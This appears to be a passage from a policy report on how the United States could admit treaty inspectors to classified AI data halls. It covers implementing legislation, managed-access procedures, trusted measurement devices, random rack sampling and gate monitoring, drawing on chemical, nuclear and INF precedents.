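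Congress enacted the second model, for the IAEA's Additional Protocol, on December 18, 2006. Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the government again needs the site's consent or a warrant for most visits. It can get an administrative warrant by showing either that it chose the site under a neutral plan or that it has specific evidence that a declaration is wrong or incomplete. A warrant based on such evidence would suit an AI treaty better than the criminal warrant in the chemical act. If the power supply to the example campus implied 5,000 more chips than the company had declared, that might justify a warrant without anyone accusing the company of a crime.

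The nuclear act also allows entry without consent or a warrant when the protocol requires access at two hours' notice or less, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment permits. Courts would therefore have to decide when such entry is constitutional. A similar rule for AI inspections would also do little to help inspectors surprise an operator, who can stop a training run in seconds.

Anyone who obstructs a visit faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, and possibly up to five years in prison. The fine would do little to deter a cloud company. If Hall D's chips earn $2 an hour each, the hall brings in $192,000 a day. An AI act would need larger fines or have to rely on the threat of prison for managers.

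The nuclear act bars citizens of any country that the secretary of state has designated a sponsor of terrorism from entering the United States to carry out an inspection. China is not on that list, so the same clause in an AI act would exclude Iranian inspectors but not Chinese ones. Congress might want to add China to the clause, but Beijing would probably respond by excluding Americans. A rule barring each country's inspectors from the other's classified halls would treat both countries equally.

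The U.S. Code also requires federal escorts at all times and a new assessment of spying and other security risks at least every five years. The president must give Congress a list of sites 60 days before declaring them to the IAEA, and must certify that every agency with a security interest has examined each one. An AI act could use the same kind of review to make agencies raise any objections to declaring Hall D before the figures reach the inspectorate.

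In addition to the protocol's national security exclusion, the U.S. Code provides that nothing in the nuclear act permits anyone to disclose classified information to the IAEA. Copying that clause into an AI act would defeat the act's purpose, because inspectors could enter Hall D but could not learn how many chips it held.

### A precedent for sharing secrets

Congress has opened some of its most closely guarded secrets to treaty verification before. The Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, generally forbids the exchange of Restricted Data with other countries. On October 5, 1994, Congress added a new exception as section 144(d). It lets the president authorize the Energy Department to share Restricted Data with "another nation" where this is necessary for any of four purposes:

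1. controlling and accounting for fissile material and other weapons material
2. controlling and accounting for nuclear weapons
3. verifying a treaty
4. setting international standards for classifying such data

The Defense Department can share Formerly Restricted Data, such as stockpile figures, for the same purposes. In each case the president must find that sharing will promote the security of both countries and will not create an unreasonable risk. The two countries must also make a formal agreement for cooperation.

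The amendment's immediate aim was to let the US share warhead data with Russia, but the text does not name Russia and, on its face, could also cover China. It would not cover an international inspectorate, because that is not a nation. Another part of the same section mentions regional defense organizations separately, which suggests that Congress names organizations when it means to include them. If logs from Hall D might contain Restricted Data, a treaty with international inspectors would need a further amendment.

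The section is a good model for an AI act because it is narrow. Congress could let the president authorize disclosure of the facts listed in the treaty to named inspectors, solely to check compliance. Agencies would keep control of everything else.

In 1995 the United States proposed an agreement with Russia to exchange stockpile data, but Russia broke off the talks that year. Congress soon became more cautious too. A 1996 law, in the U.S. Code's *Safeguards and Security Matters*, bars the energy secretary from letting the IAEA inspect a nuclear weapons facility before certifying to Congress that the visit will reveal no Restricted Data. Congress can allow disclosure in one law and restrict it in another, so an AI act should state that it overrides earlier restrictions.

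### What an AI act would have to add

Neither earlier act had to get a foreigner into a working intelligence room, so an AI act would need several new parts.

First, the act should protect people from prosecution by stating that disclosures that comply with it do not violate the espionage statutes, some of which have no clear exception for authorized disclosures. This protection should cover company employees and inspectors as well as officials.

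In the act, Congress also has to make two exceptions to the ban on Chinese access to the Defense Department's clouds, one for inspectors under federal escort and another for the findings they send home.

The contractor security rules need a new category of visit for treaty inspectors. The Defense Department issued those rules and could add the category without a new statute. For these visits, the department should accept a request from the national authority instead of an embassy, treat the inspection as a US government program, and let the company explain what is off limits. It should also specify which questions from inspectors the company need not report as possible espionage, and state that an ordinary right of inspection does not count as foreign influence over the company. Federal law exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from the usual public comment period, so the department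 could act fairly quickly.

The director of national intelligence could make similar changes for the back room by recognizing the inspectorate as a possible recipient of intelligence and adding treaty inspectors to the technical rules for SCIFs. For exports, the Commerce Department could add a paragraph on AI to License Exception GOV. The State Department would need to add a matching exemption for the small amount of military technical data that inspectors could not avoid seeing.

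The simplest way to open Hall D would be a contract clause in which the company agreed to treaty inspections in return for the government's business. But the chemical act bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for a purpose related to the convention, as a condition of a federal contract. A company that consents in advance to searches without a warrant arguably waives such a right, so copying this provision into an AI act would rule out the clause. Congress should leave the provision out, or at least exempt contracts for classified computing.

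The clause should also cover costs. Under the chemical act, the government collects figures on what inspections cost companies, but the act does not generally reimburse them. If Hall D stood idle for a full 84-hour inspection, the lost revenue at $2 an hour for each chip would be:

4,000 × 84 × $2 = $672,000

The agency could agree to pay this and to excuse the company from its usual promises about availability. It might also have to pay for preparation. The chemical act lets the Defense Department help private sites prepare, but not those under contract for government use, which would probably exclude Hall D.

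Finally, the act must keep inspection reports confidential. The U.S. Code exempts companies' business secrets obtained under the chemical convention from public records requests, and an official who leaks them can go to prison for five years. The nuclear act exempts everything the government acquires under the protocol. This broader rule would suit AI better, since a harmless figure about one hall can reveal a secret about another. Congressional committees should still be able to see the reports, as they can under the chemical act.

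The table puts the work in order. The agencies could draft steps 8 to 12 while Congress was still debating steps 2 to 6.

| Step | Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve what negotiators may offer on classified halls | The agencies that control the information |
| 2 | Approve the agreement | Two-thirds of the Senate, or both houses by ordinary legislation |
| 3 | Set rules for notice, escorts, warrants and penalties, and make forbidden training runs an offense | Congress |
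| 4 | Allow disclosure of listed facts and protect those who disclose them | Congress for the criminal statutes, the president for most disclosure decisions |
| 5 | Exempt escorted inspectors and their agreed findings from the defense-cloud ban | Congress |
| 6 | Provide money, confidentiality and a way to claim damages, and extend section 144(d) to an inspectorate if necessary | Congress |
| 7 | Divide the work among departments | The president, by executive order |
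| 8 | Create a visit category for treaty inspectors in the contractor security rules | The Defense Department |
| 9 | Change the intelligence disclosure rules and the SCIF specifications | The director of national intelligence |
| 10 | Add an export exception for commercial technology | The Commerce Department |
| 11 | Add an exemption for military technical data | The State Department, with a presidential waiver of the 1989 restrictions if China would receive any |
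| 12 | Amend the contracts for Hall D, including who pays | Each contracting agency, with the company's agreement |
| 13 | Negotiate a facility agreement for the campus | The national authority and the inspectorate |

### How long it took before

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris on January 13, 1993, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. International inspectors first visited an American commercial chemical plant more than seven years later, and the process took even longer for the Additional Protocol.

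| Stage | Chemical Weapons Convention | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| US signature | January 1993 | June 1998 |
| Senate consent | April 1997 | March 2004 |
| Implementing act | October 1998 | December 2006 |
| Executive order dividing the work | June 1999 | February 2008 |
| Entry into force for the United States | April 1997 | January 2009 |
| First inspection of private industry | May 2000 | After the first US declaration, due in July 2009 |
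| Total time from signature | 7 years and 4 months | At least 11 years |

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention before it had the domestic law needed to carry it out. For three years, it could not meet its obligations on industry inspections, while companies in other member countries were already receiving inspectors. With the Additional Protocol to its nuclear safeguards agreement, the government waited until the law was in place before bringing the protocol into force. This avoided a breach but delayed the protocol by years.

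Congress passed the chemical implementing act as part of a huge spending law and the nuclear implementing act as part of a law on nuclear cooperation with India. An AI act might pass fastest as part of the annual defense authorization bill, which is also how Congress passed the defense-cloud ban.

If an AI treaty signed in early 2027 moved at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors would reach private data halls in mid-2034. By then, companies would probably have replaced most of the chips that the negotiators had in mind. The delays in the chemical case were mostly political. The Commerce Department published its draft chemical rules less than a month after the executive order, so agencies can work quickly once they have instructions.

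### Could the president act alone?

Speed is the best argument for using an executive order instead of waiting for Congress. The president already controls most classified information, can direct the agencies that write the security and export rules, and can tell the Defense Department to amend its contracts. Inspectors need no warrant if the company consents. Chemical weapons inspections are a partial precedent, since inspectors began visiting US military sites in 1997, more than a year before Congress passed the act implementing the treaty.

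This might be enough for a first visit to Hall D. If the company and both agencies agreed, the president could let three inspectors from countries such as Brazil and Kenya count the chips in the main part of the hall. The Chinese inspector might join them if the cloud ban turned out to depend on a person's location rather than citizenship.

An executive order could not force an unwilling company to admit inspectors, because it could not create the penalties or warrants that an implementing act provides. It also could not repeal the cloud ban. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential opinion in that case that the president's power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. A president might argue that diplomacy and military secrets are different,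 and that Congress cannot stop the commander in chief from showing a room to a foreign inspector. The courts might agree, but a company's lawyers would not want their client to be the test case.

China would also have doubts about the order. The next president could cancel it on their first day in office, after American inspectors had already seen the Chinese halls. Congress could also refuse to pay for the inspections, or pass a new ban if it felt the president had bypassed it.

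The president could still start by ordering trial inspections, first at commercial halls whose owners agree and then at one government-controlled classified hall. Congress would have evidence of what inspectors learned and what the visits cost before voting on a permanent law.

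## Running a managed-access inspection of a classified data hall

Suppose Congress and the agencies have made those changes, and the four inspectors now have a legal right to enter Hall D. The host must still take them past rows of military computers without revealing anything the United States has not agreed to release, and give them enough evidence to judge the American declaration. The usual method is managed access, in which the host hides sensitive items and information but must still answer the inspectors' questions. Inspectors have practiced it at chemical plants, military bases and a mock nuclear weapons laboratory. No trial in a classified data hall is publicly known, so the host at Hall D would have to adapt the methods used at those sites.

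### The chemical treaty's timetable

Part X of the verification annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules. The inspectorate names the site at least 12 hours before its team lands. The two sides then settle the perimeter, the line around the area the inspectors may examine. The country that asked for the inspection proposes one, which must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence.

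The host has 24 hours from the team's arrival to propose a different perimeter. It must enclose everything inside the requested perimeter, so the host cannot use it to leave a building out. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's perimeter becomes final.

At the example campus, the inspectors might ask for a perimeter around Hall D, and the company might offer the campus fence instead. Tucker (2002) points out in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that a larger perimeter keeps inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait but also gives a cheating host more places to hide things. The book records an expert workshop held in Washington that year.

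The table gives the longest times the rules allow, in hours after the team lands. It draws on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American companies.

| Event | Declared site, requested perimeter accepted | Undeclared site, perimeter never agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Host learns which site it is | 12 hours before landing | 12 hours before landing |
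| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 | 12 |
| Team reaches the site | 24 | 36 |
| Perimeter becomes final | 24 | 108 |
| Inspection begins | 27 | 108 |
| Inspection ends | 111 | 192 |

At an undeclared site, the host could have five days between learning the site's name and letting inspectors in. Chemical weapons work can leave traces in soil and pipes for much longer than that, but a training run leaves no physical residue to sample. Five days is also enough time to drive 20 servers away. Inspectors may watch the gates in the meantime, but they may not search private cars. At a declared site, the host has at most 39 hours if it accepts the requested perimeter, or 51 if the inspectors accept a different one. An AI treaty should therefore include classified halls in its list of declared sites.

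Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see. The annex lists measures the host may use, most of which have an equivalent in a data hall.

| Measure in the chemical treaty | Equivalent in Hall D |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers | Take down work orders, cabling diagrams and staff lists |
| Cover displays, stores and equipment | Cover screens, customer labels and encryption devices |
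| Log off computers and turn off data displays | Lock the consoles but leave the servers running |
| Limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals | Let an instrument report only yes or no |
| Let inspectors choose a given number of buildings at random | Let inspectors open a random sample of racks |
| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to some areas | Send one inspector into the back room |

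The host still has to try to show that anything it covers complies with the treaty, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive method that could work, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

Participants in Tucker's workshop thought people expected too much of managed access. The host asks for it and gets most of the benefit, and inspectors grow suspicious when the host wants to hide a lot. Under the workshop's reading of the treaty, a host can use a technique only if the inspection team agrees to it.

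### Nuclear rules and American guidance

Article 7 of the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which is much shorter, lets a country ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety and security requirements, or to prevent the release of information that could help spread nuclear weapons. But the arrangements may not stop the agency from doing what it must to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This is a good rule for Hall D because the test for any limit is whether inspectors can still reach a conclusion. A country may also say in advance where it expects to use managed access. The United States could list Hall D with its declaration so that inspectors would expect the covers.

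American military practice is more restrictive. A Department of Defense instruction requires managed access whenever an IAEA visit under the protocol might bring inspectors near a defense site, to keep them away from anything of direct national security significance. At Hall D the inspectors would have to walk among such things, so the department could not reuse the instruction unchanged.

The department has people who know how to prepare a site. In a later section of the same body of policy, issued for its treaty readiness program, the Department of Defense (2009) provides for assistance teams and for training in "arms control security countermeasures". The office that oversees special access programs, which are among the department's most closely held secrets, helps design the training.

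The most practical advice for companies is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, which covers routine chemical inspections. It suggests shrouding equipment, redacting records, planning the route to avoid sensitive areas, or "hiding in place", which means leaving a sensitive machine where it is without drawing attention to it. Hiding in place would work well in a hall full of similar racks, where a sheet over one rack would point inspectors to it.

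The handbook makes the company responsible for identifying its own business secrets, and the federal host team will not treat information as confidential unless someone has pointed it out. The team's leader decides whether an inspector's request is reasonable. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's bulletin, the team also reviews each record in a challenge inspection before inspectors see it. The records normally stay on site, and both sides sign a log when a record changes hands.

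### What trial inspections found

No country is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, so the evidence on how one might go comes from rehearsals. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held rehearsals, according to Tucker. The teams had only about ten inspectors each, so the rehearsals did not test the logistics of inspecting a very large site.

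Britain used its trials at government sites to work out how to protect military and intelligence secrets. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, told the workshop that hosts who prepared carefully had been able to offer some form of access to every building, however sensitive. That is the most encouraging result for Hall D. However, the British inspectors were looking for chemical weapons, which are usually unrelated to the other secrets in a military building, whereas Hall D's inspectors would be counting the machines that do the secret work.

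The British hosts also learned that they could be too helpful, because inspectors then felt they were being led. If hosts did not know an answer, it was better to find out than to guess. In one trial, the person playing the accusing country's observer had secret orders to collect intelligence. The host responded by confining the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse the host of concealing essential information.

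The workshop rated the briefings at trials on American military sites among the worst, because the hosts tended to tell inspectors as little as possible. During a trial in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. An inspector at Hall D who only partly understood an explanation of a network switch might report a harmless cable as suspicious.

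The closest rehearsal for inspecting a classified data hall took place in Norway in June 2009 (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). Norway played Torland, a fictional nuclear-armed country that was dismantling a weapon, and the United Kingdom played Luvania, a fictional country without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors. This reversed their real roles, so that each could see the problem from the other's side. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so nobody could learn real weapons secrets.

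The hosts took the inspectors' phones and watches, searched the inspectors with a metal detector and gave them numbered notepads. The hosts checked these notepads before any notes left the secure area. Host staff took every measurement while the inspectors watched. Outside the secure area, the inspectors had a room where they could use their own computers. At the end, the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the weapon through each stage, and the hosts were satisfied that they had given away no secrets.

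Both sides were confident despite what they called "obvious weaknesses" in the procedures. The hosts had too few staff, so the inspectors sometimes outnumbered them and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Some seals peeled off painted walls. The hosts could not seal the tools they needed for the dismantling, so they covered them, and the inspectors could not be sure what was under the covers. The two sides had settled the main terms during a visit six months earlier but still had to negotiate many details before work could start.

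A more recent exercise came closer to the question at Hall D, which is whether anything undeclared is there. In March 2023, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and its partners staged an inspection at a former Swiss air defense site to test ways of confirming that a storage site held no nuclear weapons. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes the procedures and the model protocol behind them.

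Governments could rehearse an AI inspection before they have a treaty. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites before the limits on such tests were ratified. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) urges AI researchers to do the technical work now even if an agreement looks unlikely, though it also warns that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political.

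### Who can trust the instrument?

Inspectors who want to measure Hall D's power draw or network traffic need a device that both sides trust. The host needs to know that it does not record or transmit secrets, and the inspectors that the host has not rigged it to produce reassuring readings. The easiest way for either side to be sure is to build the device itself and keep it away from the other, but they cannot both do that.

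Nuclear scientists have worked on this problem for decades. MacArthur (2001), in a report for Los Alamos National Laboratory, specified a system for measuring a classified object whose detectors could themselves produce classified data. The system had to protect those data while convincing the other side that the unclassified result represented them. An information barrier separates the classified data from the unclassified result. It compares the sensitive measurement with an agreed standard and releases only the result.

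Norway and Britain designed an information barrier and tested it in the 2009 exercise. Its detector measured the energies of gamma rays from a sealed container. The electronics compared them with those of the declared material, showed a green light for a match or a red light for no match, and deleted the data. The designers used ordinary commercial parts so that both sides could check them. At the inspectors' request, the host could swap any module for another and hand over the original for examination. Even after a measurement, inspectors could examine everything except the module that had processed the data.

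The inspectors used the barrier four times, and it correctly showed green each time. This was a success for the basic idea, but Norway and the United Kingdom only pretended to authenticate the equipment during the exercise, so the result shows only that the device worked when nobody was trying to cheat with it. The device also could not prove that the container had held a weapon in the first place, which specialists call the initialization problem.

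Later versions do more. *Investigating the method of UK* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that checks for plutonium and for the ratio of two of its isotopes, which helps to distinguish weapons material from other plutonium. American security officials have also accepted the use of a barrier with a rival present. *Third Generation Attribute Measuring System* reports that in a 2000 demonstration, with a Russian delegation present, scientists showed that measurement behind a barrier could meet security certification requirements.

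A barrier for Hall D might measure the hall's power draw many times a second, test the pattern for signs of a large training run, and show only a green or red light. It would be harder to design than the nuclear barrier because plutonium gives off gamma rays at fixed energies, while a data center operator can change how a training job draws power, perhaps by running other work alongside it. The initialization problem would also return if the device learned what "ordinary" work looked like from a sample supplied by the host, because that sample could be a disguised training run.

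Chemical inspectors have had trouble with analysis software that hides too much from them. The software has several "blinding" levels, and at the highest it shows only whether a banned chemical is present, so the chemist cannot tell whether the machine is working properly. Tucker's workshop preferred to show inspectors the full analysis while the host watched. Inspectors could not see a full analysis of secret workloads, so at Hall D they should test the device on known workloads instead. A technician could run a small training job and then an ordinary service, both on unclassified data, before and after the real measurement.

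The two sides could also discourage rigging by selecting devices at random. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices. The inspectors pick five at random to take apart and one of the others to install. If the host has rigged one device, there is a 10 percent chance that the inspectors install it and a 50 percent chance that they dismantle it. Rigging more devices would not improve the host's odds of getting one installed undetected, because the inspectors would be more likely to dismantle a rigged one. This works only if the inspectors can recognize tampering.

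The US official who authorizes Hall D's computer systems would have to approve the device, with advice from a TEMPEST specialist. For the back room, the accrediting official would also have to agree. The inspectorate's engineers need an equal right to reject the device. It would probably have to stay on site afterward, so before anyone switches it on, the inspectors should settle which parts they can examine.

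### Preparing the hall

Assume the company keeps the 3,200 chips in the main part of Hall D in 400 racks, each holding one eight-chip server. The Defense Department has agreed to declare the number of chips and to let the inspectors check it.

Preparation starts with a survey long before the inspection team arrives. The security manager walks the inspectors' route with a Defense Department disclosure officer, and they list everything visible from it, including through open doors and in reflections. The disclosure officer decides which items the inspectors may see. The company then chooses whether to cover the others, move them or change the route. For the back room, the intelligence agency's disclosure officer and the accrediting official make these decisions.

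The typical mistake in a survey is to judge each item separately. A single colored label might reveal nothing, but an inspector who walked past all 400 racks could use the labels to work out each customer's share of the hall. The hosts in the Norwegian exercise had the same worry about inspectors' requests. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest agreeing to requests only "in principle" until the host has seen all of them and can judge what they would reveal together.

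The inspectors first get a briefing of up to three hours, from a script cleared by the Defense Department. A federal escort should explain the security limits, unless the rule that bars the company from doing so has been amended. The host has to choose how much to reveal about what it has covered. If the escort explains that a cover at the end of each row hides an encryption device, and gives the device's dimensions, the inspectors can disregard it. If the host says nothing, as at the American military trials, they may spend the first day asking about it.

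The company's staff then put up the covers, and the escort checks them. Staff can replace customer labels with plain numbers from 1 to 400, which the inspectors will need later. They should leave the servers running, since a shutdown would interrupt customers and destroy evidence. The most obvious mistake is forgetting to cover a screen. Staff could also use covers big enough to hide undeclared servers, which would give the inspectors the same problem as the covered tools in the Norwegian exercise. The host can avoid this by using flat panels, or by lifting a corner of each large cover to show the outline of what is beneath.

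The company also needs enough people. If four inspectors work in two pairs, each pair would need both an escort and a technician, because a technician sliding out a server cannot also watch the inspectors. Another official should be free to answer disclosure questions. In the back room, the escort and device rules for SCIFs would probably mean admitting one inspector at a time.

### Choosing the racks

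The inspectors could open all 400 racks, but the customers would object to the interruption. If the inspectors open a random sample instead, their chance of finding undeclared chips depends on how many racks contain them.

Let *N* be the number of racks in the hall, *D* the number that hide something, and *n* the number that inspectors open. The number of possible samples is C(*N*, *n*), the number of ways to choose *n* racks out of *N*. The number of samples that miss every hidden server is C(*N* − *D*, *n*). So:

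chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

Suppose the host has put a second, undeclared server in 20 of the 400 racks, and the inspectors open 40:

1 − C(380, 40) ÷ C(400, 40) ≈ 88 percent

If only four racks have an extra server, the calculation is short enough to write out. The inspectors miss all four only if every one is among the 360 racks they leave closed:

1 − (360 × 359 × 358 × 357) ÷ (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 34 percent

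| Racks with undeclared chips | Chance of finding at least one by opening 40 | Racks to open for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 360 |
| 4 | 34 percent | 175 |
| 20 | 88 percent | 43 |
| 99 | Over 99.9 percent | 9 |

Inspectors probably do not need to be sure of finding very small violations, which would require opening nearly every rack. Four extra servers contain 32 chips, which would take about 25 years to perform the 10²⁵ operations that require notice under the example treaty. Finishing in a year would take about 790 chips, or 99 extra servers. If the host hid all of those in Hall D, inspectors who opened nine racks would have a better than 90 percent chance of finding one.

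A careful cheat would spread extra servers across many halls. If 25 halls of this size each hid four extra servers, for a total of 800 chips, inspectors who opened 40 racks in one hall would have only a 34 percent chance of catching the cheat. Opening 40 racks in each of five halls would raise that chance to about 88 percent. Opening a moderate number of racks in many halls is therefore better than opening almost every rack in one.

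These figures assume that the host cannot influence the draw. If it could exclude 20 racks, it could put every extra server in them, and the inspectors could open the other 380 without finding anything. The host must also finalize its declaration and stop moving equipment before the draw. Otherwise, it could remove servers from the chosen racks before the inspectors reach them.

Neither side should have to trust the other's random numbers. Each can write a number from 1 to 400 on a slip of paper and seal it in an envelope. They then open both envelopes and add the numbers, subtracting 400 if the total is over 400, to get the number of a rack to inspect. As long as one side has chosen at random, the other cannot steer the result. The leaders of the host and inspection teams would run the draw, but the Defense Department would have to approve the sample size beforehand.

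The inspectors may also want to choose some racks themselves, such as one that gives off unusual heat. If they used 10 of their 40 choices this way, the chance that the random draw alone would find one of four hidden servers would fall from 34 to 27 percent. That may be worthwhile if they have seen something odd.

Random selection is suitable only for things that look alike and serve the same purpose. In the fictional scenario at Tucker's workshop, the host let inspectors enter five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. On their way out, the inspectors noticed what seemed to be a high-security area, but the host refused to open it because nobody had drawn its number. If one room had hidden a weapons laboratory, inspectors would have had only a one-in-three chance of entering it. Several participants said the inspectors should have walked through the building with the doors open before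 choosing. Hall D's back room differs from the main hall in the same way, so it should have its own inspection instead of being included in the random draw.

Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still not know what the chips are doing or have done, because an open server looks the same whatever its job. The 3,200 declared chips alone could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 90 days. To learn how customers have used the hall, inspectors need power readings, logs or other evidence.

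### Reading the chips and keeping the record

When a technician slides out a server, the inspectors can count eight modules but usually cannot see the chips, which sit under metal heat sinks. To identify the chips, they can read the labels on the modules, watch the technician run a command that displays the serial numbers, or ask the technician to remove a heat sink. The Defense Department office must approve opening the servers, and the official who authorizes the computer systems must approve the command.

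Inspectors typically go wrong by checking the label and not the chip. A host could print false labels or alter the software that displays the numbers, but exposing a chip means removing its heat sink, which could damage an expensive server. The inspectors could rely on labels for most of the 40 racks, compare the labels with the numbers the software displays in ten, and ask to see the bare chips in one or two chosen at random. At 15 minutes a rack, two pairs of inspectors would need five hours for 40 racks and about 22 hours for 175, so an inspection of either size would fit within the chemical treaty's 84 hours.

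The full list of serial numbers could be classified by compilation, but the inspectors don't need it. Before the visit, the host could send a cryptographic commitment for each rack, a short string that fixes the rack's serial numbers without revealing them. After the draw, the host would reveal the numbers for only the 40 chosen racks. The inspectors would know that the host had fixed all 400 entries in advance, and they would never see the other 360. Each commitment must include a secret random number, because otherwise an analyst could guess serial numbers and test them against the string.

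Notes and photographs need approval before they leave the hall, because the inspectors would keep a copy. A disclosure officer could review the inspectors' numbered notepads at the door, as the hosts did in Norway. Inspectors often need to write down only "match" or "no match". In 2002, the OPCW's inspectors used instant film because anyone could alter a digital image, and they took two copies of each picture so that each side had one.

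Photographs matter most for the seals on the network equipment. In the Norwegian exercise, the inspectors mixed glitter into the adhesive on each seal to make a random pattern that the host could not copy. They photographed the pattern and later flicked back and forth between the old and new pictures, so that any change would show up as movement. The method worked well, but seals in awkward places were hard to photograph. At Hall D, the company should choose flat, accessible surfaces and test the adhesive on warm metal first, because a seal that falls off looks the same as one that someone has broken.

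### Settling disputes and writing the report

Suppose the racks drawn for inspection include two that the Defense Department will not open. The federal host-team leader can offer other evidence but cannot release a secret without the disclosure officer's approval. The leader might let the inspectors look in from the front while a panel hides the rest, admit only one inspector, or measure how much power the racks use. If a rack uses no more power than its one declared server should, a second server is probably not running in it. The host should not simply offer two other racks, because inspecting them would provide no evidence about the two it is protecting.

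If the inspectors reject every offer, the State Department can take the matter to the agency heads. Delay favors the host, because the chemical treaty's 84 hours run day and night. The two teams should agree on a time limit for each dispute, perhaps two hours, after which they record the disagreement and continue elsewhere. Drawing on the British trials, Walker advised meeting twice a day so that small problems don't pile up. An escort who improvises, for example by promising to open a rack the next day without first asking the agency, may make a security restriction look like a broken promise.

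The chemical treaty gives the team 72 hours after returning home to submit a preliminary report. The host receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and may ask the inspectorate not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the inspectorate decides whether to agree. It keeps the details of the suspected violation in a protected appendix. For Hall D, each agency would have to clear the facts about its own part of the hall before the inspectors left with them, because a later request to delete something would not keep it secret. The 2026 ban on access to the Defense Department's clouds could also restrict what the inspectorate sent to Beijing.

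The inspectors must word their report carefully, because 40 clean racks do not prove that the declaration is correct. They could report that all 40 matched, that the host withheld two of them and offered power readings instead, and that if 20 racks had been altered, a sample of this size would miss all of them about 12 percent of the time. If the host gets the sample size removed as a secret, readers will not know how much confidence to place in the result.

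Governments may still read too much into an inspection that finds nothing. Participants in Tucker's workshop expected a violator to refuse entry to the incriminating building, because refusing would do it less harm than getting caught. They advised the accusing country to explain at the start that the inspection was meant to clarify a concern, and that finding nothing would not prove compliance.

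## Evidence that can be gathered without entering

If the Defense Department refused to let any foreign inspector into Hall D, perhaps because the intelligence agency would not release its chip count, a managed-access treaty would still require the United States to offer other evidence. It could let inspectors watch the loading dock, give them power and cooling readings, move classified work away from inspected halls, or send in Americans who already hold clearances.

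### Watching the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The best precedent for inspecting a site from outside is the monitoring of missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. According to an official history, the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, 24 American inspectors arrived at the Votkinsk plant on July 2, 1988, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived the same day at the Hercules company's rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams watched the exits day and night and patrolled the fence, but could not go inside.

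The Americans had to tell two similar missiles apart. Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which it allowed. Both left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters. The Americans therefore installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar, to measure the second stage through the canister. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year to look at the missile inside, but they never saw the assembly line.

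The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, required the host to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle that left, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light to contain one. If the host said a large covered object was something other than a banned missile, the host had to prove it.

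The Utah plant is the closer parallel to a cloud campus, because a private company, Hercules, owned it and kept working there. Hercules stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, this was the only American defense plant ever under continuous Soviet inspection. The company put a nine-foot fence around 185 acres, and the government built a single exit road for large loads. Between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went each week, and the Soviet inspectors checked large cargo with a measuring tape and a fixed rod.

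Even from outside, inspectors needed the host's cooperation to use their instruments. In March 1990, Soviet officials had not yet agreed that CargoScan was ready and refused to let the Americans scan a railcar carrying a missile. The car sat in the American compound for eight days before the Soviets opened the canister for a visual check and took the car away unscanned. They sent out two more the same day. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Secretary of State James Baker protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out new procedures. Scanning began by the end of the month, almost 21 months after the first inspectors arrived. The two sides at Hall D should therefore agree on how to operate each instrument before the treaty takes effect, and have a simpler method as a backup.

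### A gate at Hall D

The missile inspectors checked what left the plant. At Hall D, inspectors would care more about what arrived, because new chips add computing power. They would also record removals, since the company could send old chips to an undeclared site. The running total is:

chips in the hall = starting count + chips delivered − chips removed

If Hall D starts with 4,000 chips, receives 320 and sends away 160, it should have 4,160.

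The loading dock is a good place to count chips because a new server contains no secrets. A technician could open it and show the inspectors eight chips without covering anything. US security officers would still worry about tampering, so the inspectors should not touch the server.

Smuggling would be easier than at a missile plant because, although an eight-chip server can weigh more than 100 kilograms, a single chip would fit in a briefcase. But loose chips are of little use without the boards that connect them, so inspectors should watch for server boards as well as chips. A year-long run above the example treaty's threshold would need about 99 servers.

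The larger problem is that inspectors at the dock would learn only how much the number of chips had changed, so they would also need a starting count. In a new hall that count is zero, but in Hall D someone would have to count the existing chips or trace them from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from MIRI, suggests monitoring chip factories for this purpose.

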